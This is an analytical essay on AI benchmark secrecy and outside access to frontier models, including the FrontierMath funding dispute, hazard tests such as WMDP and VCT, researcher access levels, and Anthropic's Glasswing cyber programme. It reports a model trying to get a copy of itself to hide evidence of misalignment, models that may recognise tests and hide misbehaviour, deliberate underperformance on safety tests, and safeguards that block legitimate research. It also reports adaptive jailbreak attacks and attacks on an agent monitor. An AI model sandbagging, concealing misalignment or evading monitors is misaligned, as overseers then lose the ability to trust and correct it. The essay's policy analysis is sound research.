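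The developer has a harder time proving its chatbot's safety to others. MLCommons restricts what companies may publish about practice results, and only an official test produces a grade they can advertise. A developer also can't use the grade of the model it builds on. If it adds its own system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, to a model graded Very Good, it must present the product as untested. This is fair to customers, because a new system prompt can make a chatbot less safe, but it affects small companies, which often build products this way.

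For the first published results, MLCommons chose models from the four companies that attracted the most public interest, along with an older open model as a control. Companies that sponsored the project could also have their systems included. Sponsors probably paid for work that everyone could use, but a small company without a sponsorship budget was less likely to get an early grade.

Tests in languages other than English have taken longer to arrive. MLCommons has published results in English and French and lists a Chinese version, while Hindi is still in development. The main suppliers of the Hindi prompts could use machine translation with human revision. MLCommons also hired Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. These should be closer than translated prompts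 to what Hindi speakers type. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, has been studying which African languages are ready for a test.

A new set of prompts is useful only if the evaluator can understand the answers. Ghosh and colleagues point out that language models and automatic evaluators cover many African languages poorly. They also concede that the rules for judging answers follow American cultural norms, and that the public had no formal chance to comment on them. A developer in Nairobi can translate the 1,200 demo prompts into Swahili, but may then have to pay people to mark the answers. Funding evaluators in other languages would help with this and wouldn't make the English test less accurate, while publishing the secret prompts wouldn't help.

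Fixed lists of prompts are also easier for a model to withstand than a determined attacker. In a study supported by MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval built a tool that keeps adapting its prompts to the model it is attacking. In early results, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A test like this has no fixed list for a developer to memorise. But the tool would be much more useful to an attacker than 1,200 fixed prompts, so its owner has a stronger reason to limit access.

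### FrontierMath: the funder's copy

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Each answer is a single exact number, so a computer can mark it and guessing is very unlikely to work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author contributed problems to a later and harder part, reports that models solved 2% at first and that the organisers didn't expect them to get past 5%. Within months they solved 10% to 25%. Some of the mathematicians involved hoped the test would give warning of dangerous advances.

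Epoch AI had its contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to put the problems into email or common online editors. But many of them didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's contract kept it from naming the company until around 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and all the solutions except 50, which Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contributors had therefore been keeping the problems secret from every AI company except OpenAI.

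The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the arrangement widely known. Commenters criticized the secrecy and also pointed out that a company with its own copy can test hundreds of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, so it can benefit without training on any of the problems. A rival that sends finished models to Epoch AI learns how good they are but gets much less help improving them. Some contributors felt that OpenAI had used their work to speed up the progress they wanted to monitor.

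Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported the idea of a held-back set. Critics asked for the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written agreement would help, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept to it, and companies don't always notice what is in their training data. The held-back set also came too late for o3, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that the set was still being developed and that Epoch AI couldn't yet vouch for OpenAI's score. OpenAI's staff denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

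There is now some evidence on whether the access distorted the scores. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see the solutions to 237 of the 290 main problems, and both the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 in the hardest part, Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and worse on the Tier 4 problems it had:

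| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Main problems | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither gap is statistically significant. The first is about 1.3 times its standard error. If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should also have solved far more than 52% of the problems that came with them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-back 20.

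These figures make crude memorisation very unlikely, but they don't resolve the critics' main complaint. If OpenAI used the problems to choose between experimental models, its models would probably have become better at mathematics generally and improved on both sets. The scores would still be accurate, but OpenAI would have had a tool for improving its models that its competitors lacked. The held-back set should therefore mostly reassure people who worry about honest scores, but not those who worry about fairness or the speed of progress.

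Defenders of the arrangement argued that informing the public about AI's abilities was worth some acceleration. Without OpenAI's money, there might have been no test, or a much smaller one. One commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI had approached several funders before it made the deal. But OpenAI could have paid for the test and, like other developers, received only its scores. For example, *AI co-mathematician* (May 2026) reported that a system for assisting mathematicians had solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI typed in the problems itself, and the system's developers neither saw them nor watched the system work.

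Secrecy also made errors harder to find, which affected everyone. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Outsiders could read only a few samples, so mathematicians who might have noticed the mistakes had no chance to. The owner of a secret test has to pay for more checking than the owner of a public one, and should probably invite outside experts to do some of it.

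### Two tests of hazardous biology

Test questions about dangerous knowledge present a second problem, because they could help someone who wants to cause harm. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) handle this in opposite ways.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published *The WMDP Benchmark* because existing tests of hazardous knowledge were private, which kept most researchers from working on ways to reduce the danger. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,273 on biology and the rest on chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge that is related to dangerous work or leads up to it, on the theory that a model with this knowledge probably has the dangerous knowledge too. Experts removed sensitive material before release. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

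Li and colleagues also used the test to develop an unlearning method, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous material. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from about 64% to 31%, while the model's general knowledge score fell only from 58% to 57%. Since the questions were public, other researchers could check whether the model had really forgotten the material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the supposedly forgotten abilities. Without such checks, developers would have had more reason to rely on a safeguard that was easy to undo.

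Others found weaknesses in the questions themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP to study models that had dangerous biology filtered out of their training data. It set aside about a third of the biology questions because a model could guess the answers by tricks such as choosing the longest option, and used the remaining questions to measure the effect of the filtering.

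Making a test's questions public, as WMDP does, can distort its results in either direction. A model that has learned the answers looks more dangerous than it is. But a developer who wants a reassuring result could train a model to get these questions wrong. If a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and has learned to miss a random 30% of those, it scores 56%. Anyone using WMDP to decide whether to release a model therefore also needs secret questions.

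VCT comes from a team led by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes 322 questions, many with images, that dozens of virologists helped to write. The model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, which often depends on experience that nobody has written down. Each question comes with several statements, and the model has to pick all the correct ones and no others.

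Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1%, even though they got questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. On this kind of question, many people could now get better advice from a public chatbot than from the average specialist. This is worrying because the same advice is useful to a medical researcher and to somebody with bad intentions. The result doesn't show, however, that a novice could use the advice successfully in a laboratory.

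The VCT team didn't publish the full set of questions, to keep them out of training data. Misuse is also a concern. VCT is valuable because it is close to real laboratory work, so keeping its questions one step removed from dangerous knowledge, as WMDP deliberately does, would make it a worse test. Under the break-even rule for misuse, an owner should accept only a tiny chance of harm when the possible harm is a pandemic. But the 322 questions would probably add little to what an attacker could get by asking a strong model directly, so keeping them out of training data is the stronger reason for secrecy.

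Anyone with a suitable computer can run WMDP, including a student with a small open model, but nobody can be sure that a good result is genuine. Anthropic and xAI have reported VCT scores for their own models, but a university group or small company that publishes open weights has to ask for access, and may not know whom to ask or be able to show that it can keep the questions safe. This matters because nobody can recall open weights if a later test shows that the model is dangerous.

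Governments have also begun to commission secret tests. Scale AI, a data company, and a US government testing centre developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 frontier models got roughly 67% right, and that models usually answered even when they identified a question as open to misuse. Max Fenkell of Scale defended keeping the questions private, saying that models overfit to widely circulated tests.

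### Whose interest secrecy serves

A restriction that protects a test's accuracy has to apply to everyone whose models take the test. AILuminate's hidden prompts meet this standard if MLCommons also keeps them from its own participants, who include people from Google, OpenAI and other companies whose chatbots it grades. FrontierMath's terms did not meet it, because OpenAI had its own copy of the problems. Keeping them from Google or Anthropic protected the scores, but OpenAI's copy helped only OpenAI. That access may have been necessary to get the test built, in which case the public still benefited overall. But it could have had a time limit, like a patent, and the contributors should have known about it before they wrote any problems.

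Giving every developer a copy of secret test questions can reduce total benefit, but the owner can still share much of the benefit by running the test for them. Suppose an accurate test is worth 100 to the public, and ten small developers would each gain 2 from having the questions. If each copy reduces the test's public value by 5%, ten copies reduce it to about 60, and the total is about 80 with the developers' gains included. If the owner runs the test for them instead, each developer might gain 1.5 while the owner loses 0.5 per developer, which brings the total to 110. Those developers need a score and a list of the areas where their model did badly, and they can get both without seeing the questions.

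The owner of VCT could do this for developers of open models, who can send their weights without giving away any secrets. Developers of closed models would need an API or something like Google's enclave. Such a service takes staff time and computing, and an owner with a small budget may reasonably decline to provide it. In that case, a government or foundation could pay for the service without making the questions any less secret.

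Owners should also publish retired questions unless they are hazardous. MLCommons has reserved the right to release its prompts under a public licence. Publishing retired questions would give small developers better practice material, and outsiders could look for the kind of errors that Epoch AI took more than a year to correct.

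## Outside researchers' access to frontier models

A company can let outside safety researchers experiment on a closed model while keeping its weights on the company's computers. What the researchers can learn depends on which experiments the company allows. The owner of a secret test can protect it in a similar way, by running it on other people's models without showing anyone the questions.

### What researchers can do with a closed model

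Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted the possible kinds of access into five categories.

| Category | What the researcher can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts, collect answers, perhaps see how likely each token was | How often does the model help with a dangerous request? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Can a user train away its refusals? |
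| Inspecting | Read its weights and internal activity | Can it tell that it is taking a test? |
| Modifying | Change the weights or activity during a run | Does switching off one part stop a behaviour? |
| "Meta" | Study the training data, earlier snapshots or sister models of other sizes | Did the model copy a behaviour from its data? |

Anyone with an API account can sample from a closed model, and some companies also sell a basic form of fine-tuning. To inspect or modify a model's internals, researchers need the weights or a service that runs their code where the weights are hosted, as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does for open models.

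Small differences within a category of access also matter. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the company reveals the probability of every token in a text the tester supplies, the tester can enter the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities to get 1 in 10,000 from a single run. But this works only for wordings the tester has already thought of, because the same advice in other words has a different probability.

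Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 safety papers published between 2020 and early 2023. In 32, the researchers studied models they or their organisation had built. Another 22 used open models, and only 6 relied on an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers used an API. The sample leans towards industry because they started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. Only one of the 18 academic papers used an in-house model.

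Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers because the survey couldn't count projects that nobody attempted. Seven of them, all academics, said that access often decided whether they took on a project. Others complained about missing information. One researcher had explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its makers had trained it on human feedback, and learned after publication that they hadn't.

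Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would show token probabilities and which model is answering, allow fine-tuning, and keep old versions available. Token probabilities can reveal trade secrets, however, such as the size of a model's internal layers.

### Three levels for evaluators

A researcher who can't get access to one model can often study another, but an evaluator who has to test a particular model before its release can't switch, and the company also sets the deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

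| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Outputs, written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters that testers can turn off | System prompt, topics left out of training, list of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities and unrestricted fine-tuning | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Big jumps in ability |
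| AL3 (white-box) | Full internal activity, training with the tester's own objective | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Models whose release depends on the result |

In practice, companies had often given evaluators less than AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from open models, where such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting missed.

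Deeper access becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already seen a model try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An evaluator who sees only outputs can't easily tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or is hiding it better. METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

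### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Researchers also use models as assistants that write code, run experiments and check arguments. For this work they mainly need a capable, affordable model that rarely refuses requests. Researchers who study a model itself may need to examine its internals or retrain it, but an older version is often enough.

*Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026) is mostly about this second need. Nardo calls the difference between what a company's employees can use and what outside safety researchers can use the "model access gap". The gap can open because a company never releases its best model, releases it months late, adds safeguards that block legitimate research, charges too much, or keeps its best training techniques to itself. When Nardo wrote, at the start of July 2026, the strongest models weren't on sale to the public.

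Nardo argues that outside groups will have billions of dollars to spend on AI labour, and that the money would achieve less if spent on an older model. How much would be wasted depends on how fast AI improves. The table gives Nardo's figures for how many times faster software research would go with AI help, based on a forecast called the AI Futures model. Nardo marked the two smaller figures for June 2028 as guesses.

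| Date | Best internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In June 2028, an insider would work about twice as fast as an outsider with a model six months older. By February 2029, with the same six-month gap, the insider would be 25 times as fast. Nardo therefore thinks closing the gap might be worth more than giving outside organisations ten times as many staff.

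Nardo concedes that the table probably overstates the gap, since outsiders do less software work than insiders. The overstatement could be very large. If AI makes a share s of a project u times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/u}$$

In the February 2029 figures, u is 84 for insiders and 3.3 for outsiders, whose model is six months older. If AI speeds up 90% of the work, insiders go 9 times faster than without AI and outsiders 2.7 times, so the gap is about 3.4 instead of 25. If AI speeds up only half the work, the gap is 1.3. It reaches ten only if AI speeds up about 98% of the work. Hiring ten times as many people also has diminishing returns, which supports Nardo's comparison a little. But the case for parity depends mainly on how much of safety research AI can do, and interviews with a company's staff or negotiations with a regulator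 will be slower to automate than experiments.

One commenter on the post argued that arrangements letting outsiders use a model safely would also help many people inside the companies. Only one company can be in the lead when safety work matters most, so a safety researcher at any of the big three will probably not be working at the leading one. Even the leading company might limit its best model to a small group of staff.

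### Do safeguards get in the way?

Nardo expected refusals to be a minor problem and hadn't seen safety researchers complain about them. Several then complained in the comments. One said that safeguards against hacking were a huge issue for research on AI control, which studies how to stop untrusted models from doing damage. A researcher at Forethought, which studies long-term strategy, reported that Anthropic's Fable model blocked ordinary document reviews reasonably often. Someone else had used about 2 million tokens of Fable for interpretability work on small models without trouble.

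These are anecdotes, and some of the blocks may have come from biology filters set off by a stray phrase. A company could settle this by counting how often its filters block researchers whose identity it has already checked.

Access to study a model doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, but that doesn't mean METR's staff could use that version for their other research. Commenters knew of schemes that relax hacking safeguards for approved organisations, but none that relax the limits on AI research.

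### Theft, leaks, cost and trust

Companies have good reasons for caution. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists risks including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from its answers, stolen passwords, and access that outlasts the project. The list was developed with 39 experts and support from Google. Because the risks grow with the permissions granted, the paper suggests matching security measures to the type of access.

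Most of these risks have known remedies. Researchers can use accounts that expire, work through an interface that doesn't expose the model's weights, and sign contracts that forbid disclosure. Outside groups can also take their own steps to protect secrets. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels, and most of its own staff can't see material at the strictest level.

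A commenter on Nardo's post estimated that risk wouldn't rise much if there were about a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access. If an outsider is as likely to leak as an employee, leaks would still rise by about a fifth, and they could rise more if an outside group has weaker security. The better argument for access is that companies already have to guard against dishonest employees and hackers who take over an employee's account, and much of that protection would work for outsiders with little extra work.

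Cost is a more serious objection when processors are scarce. Nardo suggests charging outsiders for computing without a markup. But if every processor is busy, a researcher's requests displace a paying customer's, and a price without a markup doesn't cover that loss. The total benefit then rises only if the safety work is worth more than what the customer would have done.

Outsiders also need to trust the companies. In the same discussion, a METR researcher was unsure how much staff could say about their access to versions of released models that lack the limits on AI research. One commenter defended silence, arguing that publicity would lead other groups to pester the companies for the same treatment. Another called it clearly very bad if evaluators had barred themselves from raising such problems. The second view is more convincing because the companies can easily refuse requests, and nobody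 can judge whether access is fair without knowing who has it.

### What companies offered in 2026

The most widely available help is funding to use public models. Anthropic gives free API credits to safety and alignment researchers, who apply with details of their team and topic, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Its fellowship provides four months of funding and mentorship and is open to people regardless of previous experience. Two groups were due to start in May and July 2026. Anthropic says that fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, and that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. So a lot of publishable safety research needs no special access, although the number of papers doesn't show which questions fellows had to avoid without it.

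Early access to unreleased models goes to a much smaller group. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final candidates. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

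In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring evaluators inside. The table shows the terms for some of them.

| Evaluator | Company | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see, but no customer data or model architecture | Its findings, minus narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
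| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the Anthropic terms, and IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports those for Goodfire. Apollo's four months are about four times as long as the 20 working days in the EU code. Goodfire's project would also let outsiders look inside a closed model, which no evaluator had managed to do by January.

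OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the programme didn't keep that promise. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

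The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. An evaluator that hopes for other contracts has a reason to be lenient. A group of evaluators wrote an open letter against such business ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

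METR and Apollo together have a dozen people inside OpenAI and Anthropic. These places go to established organisations, so a doctoral student or an independent researcher can hope only for credits or a fellowship. Groups that campaign against the companies can't expect much either, since access depends on goodwill. Even a government body can lose its place. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the UK's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Good security doesn't guarantee access either. Nardo points out that Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos because they run critical software.

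### Open weights as the other route

Researchers who can download a model don't need its developer's permission to study it. METR lists its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but it tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without any company's involvement. Anyone with the weights has the first four of Bucknall and Trager's categories of access and can publish results the developer dislikes. These terms apply to everyone. Researchers don't all have the same hardware, but shared servers such as NDIF partly make up for this.

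The drawback for researchers is that open models lag behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and in AISI's 2026 hacking tests the lag was near the bottom of that range. This matters little for studying how models store facts, but more for studying an ability that has only just appeared. For researchers who want a fast assistant, the lag is the gap Nardo describes.

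AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for publishing the weights of even the most capable models. If only a few companies control them, users have to trust assurances they can't check, whereas auditors can search an open model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it. Specialists can also adapt open models, and developers had already shared 140,000 variants of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. The essay accepts that open models are easier to misuse and impossible to withdraw. But it treats a model's own safeguards as one defence among several, since banks can block payments and suppliers can control dangerous materials. It supports restricting a model only when there is strong evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce, and it judged that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages.

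That judgement was easier to defend in August 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos. *Beyond the Binary* had already warned that the lack of a catastrophe so far wasn't evidence of safety. It also describes how people who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can weaken its safeguards by accident, and how standard tests often miss the change.

Both sides would accept independent testing before release. They disagree about what a developer should do when the tests are inconclusive. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a good reason to wait. A developer who holds a model back for six months can still publish it, and the testers may learn something in the meantime. This reason no longer applies once another open model can do the same things.

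The argument continued in 2026 under Nardo's post, where it covered access of any kind. Nardo thought things would probably go better if the public had models as good as the insiders', partly because this would make it harder for a few people to concentrate power. A commenter preferred to end public access as a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but keep access for safety organisations. Safety researchers could do fairly well under a compromise in which companies publish models somewhat behind the frontier and give vetted researchers access to the newest ones, though it would work badly for those the companies turn away.

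### Would wider access raise the total?

Giving outside researchers more credits for public models would almost certainly raise the total benefit and spread it more evenly. The public can already buy access to these models, so adding another researcher creates hardly any danger. Credits use computing power, but a company can limit them or offer them when demand is low.

Each additional team given deep access to a model finds fewer new flaws. If every team independently finds 30% of the serious flaws and has a 1% chance of leaking something important, a second team adds only 21% of the flaws on average, but raises the chance of a leak by about as much as the first.

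| Teams | Flaws found | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 6 | 88% | 6% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |

Going from one team to three more than doubles what the company learns, while the last four teams add only nine percentage points. Teams that use similar methods would overlap more, so a company gains most from admitting groups that work differently. Once it has admitted a handful, publishing their findings is a safer way to spread the benefit than admitting more teams. The trade-off is therefore between a few teams and many. Anthropic had given only METR its highest level of access by October, so it was probably still well short of the point where that trade-off begins.

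Some evidence suggests that outsiders find things insiders miss. METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But nobody knows how many they would have found with less access, or how many OpenAI's staff would have found in the same three weeks.

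A company could measure the value of deeper access by planting known flaws in a model and giving similar teams different levels of access to it. If teams with white-box access (AL3) found hardly more flaws than teams with black-box access, AL3 wouldn't be worth its risks. To test the value of credits, a company with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners' work with the losers' a year later. It should judge the work by what other researchers or developers use, because credits can easily lead to more papers without making anyone safer.

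Leaks are harder to study because a careful company aims to have none. But companies could report security incidents and near misses for both outsiders and their own staff, along with the number of people in each group. Without the staff figures, an honest count of outsiders' mistakes wouldn't show whether outsiders are the greater risk.

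## AI models reserved for cyber defenders: Project Glasswing

Outside researchers mostly want access to frontier models to learn how they behave, but companies that run banks, web browsers and power grids want it because the newest models are very good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Seven months of published figures now give some idea of what this kind of managed access achieved.

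### One list of flaws, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets somebody do what the owner never intended, such as reading private records or shutting down a machine. Finding one used to take a skilled person a lot of patient reading. A model can now do much of that work, for an attacker as easily as for the software's owner. Their requests look alike, so a filter can't easily block the attacker's and allow the owner's. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use".

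Timing can still favour the defender. A repaired flaw is no use against a machine that has installed the repair, so defenders who get the model a few months before attackers get something similar can remove some flaws for good. Imagine that widely used software contains N = 1,200 serious flaws and that defenders have a head start of T = 6 months. Each month they can find d = 500 flaws, verify v = 150 and repair r = 100. The number they remove before attackers catch up is

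$$\min\{N,\; T \times \min(d, v, r)\}$$

which comes to 600. A model that found flaws twice as fast would leave the result at 600, while fifty more repairs a month would raise it to 900.

Claude Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing model, is a general-purpose system, so by giving defenders a head start, Anthropic also withheld it from people who would have used it for harmless work. The head start increases total benefit only if the attacks it prevents would have done more harm than the lost uses would have done good.

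The head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that AISI measured in its cyber tests, they would catch up between August and November 2026.

### Three strategies for three levels of risk

The idea behind Glasswing was already in print. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. IAPS described three strategies:

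| Strategy | Level of risk | Who gets access | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower, such as the abilities of widely available open models | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium, and sometimes higher | Vetted defenders, with fewer limits for the most capable | Complicated to run, and slow for honest applicants |
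| Deny by Default | Highest, such as a model that gives a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A select few | Other defenders fall behind |

Developers would judge a model's risk by its skill at hacking. IAPS borrowed a scale from the UK's AISI that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that scores 2 in one area of hacking and 5 in another counts as a 5, much as the highest score decides the tier in Toh and Jain's scheme. The developer then rates defenders on how securely they could use the model and how many people depend on them. In one example, makers of operating systems get nearly unrestricted access, while small security firms get a version that can show a flaw is real but can't plan an attack. The ordinary safeguards stay in place for everyone else.

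Unlike a scheme based only on risk, even Deny by Default has to help some defenders. IAPS worried about an "offensive overhang", in which attackers steal a powerful model or build their own before defenders have any experience of one. It also saw that strict tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, since water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets with little money for security. In response, it favoured software suppliers and security companies, whose work also protects their customers.

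This makes sense for flaws in shared software, where the best-shot rule applies and a clinic needs only the supplier's fix. It doesn't work for mistakes a clinic made in its own settings, because no supplier's update will correct them.

IAPS also sketched four example schemes. In one, AI developers would bring together a small, trusted group of major defenders to reduce flaws in software. Less than a year later, Anthropic started a very similar scheme, Project Glasswing.

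### How Glasswing grew

Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and much of it depends on volunteers.

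Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers (the people who look after a program's code) had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they included providers of power, water and healthcare, and that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A provider that cared only about total benefit would choose similarly, because repairs at these organisations protect the most people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations left out had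 spent two months lobbying for access. Some probably had commercial reasons as well as security ones. The first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so smaller rivals had to compete against companies that already had the model.

In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, useful to more people without giving them direct access to it. It put the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and suggests repairs, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. A customer receives a list of suggested repairs, for example, but can't ask the model for anything else. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer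 the model.

### The three tiers of October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos models. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with results from a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to plan and carry out simulated cyber operations with several stages. A red team tests an organisation's defences by imitating an attacker.

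| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Also authorised simulated attacks | Also authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
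| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Test attempts that succeeded | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 | About 68% |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts on the first prompt when users had no approval. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point. This is good evidence that the lowest tier is not very useful for a full attack, but the test didn't measure how often the filters interrupt honest defensive work.

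Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing, and the model did as well as it does without them. Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on choosing and monitoring users to prevent misuse in that tier. Under the break-even rule, the filters do little to reduce the harm H that a dishonest user could cause, so the chance p of admitting one has to be very small. Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and, in most cases, stored records of use. It also blocks the most destructive actions in this tier, such as deploying ransomware.

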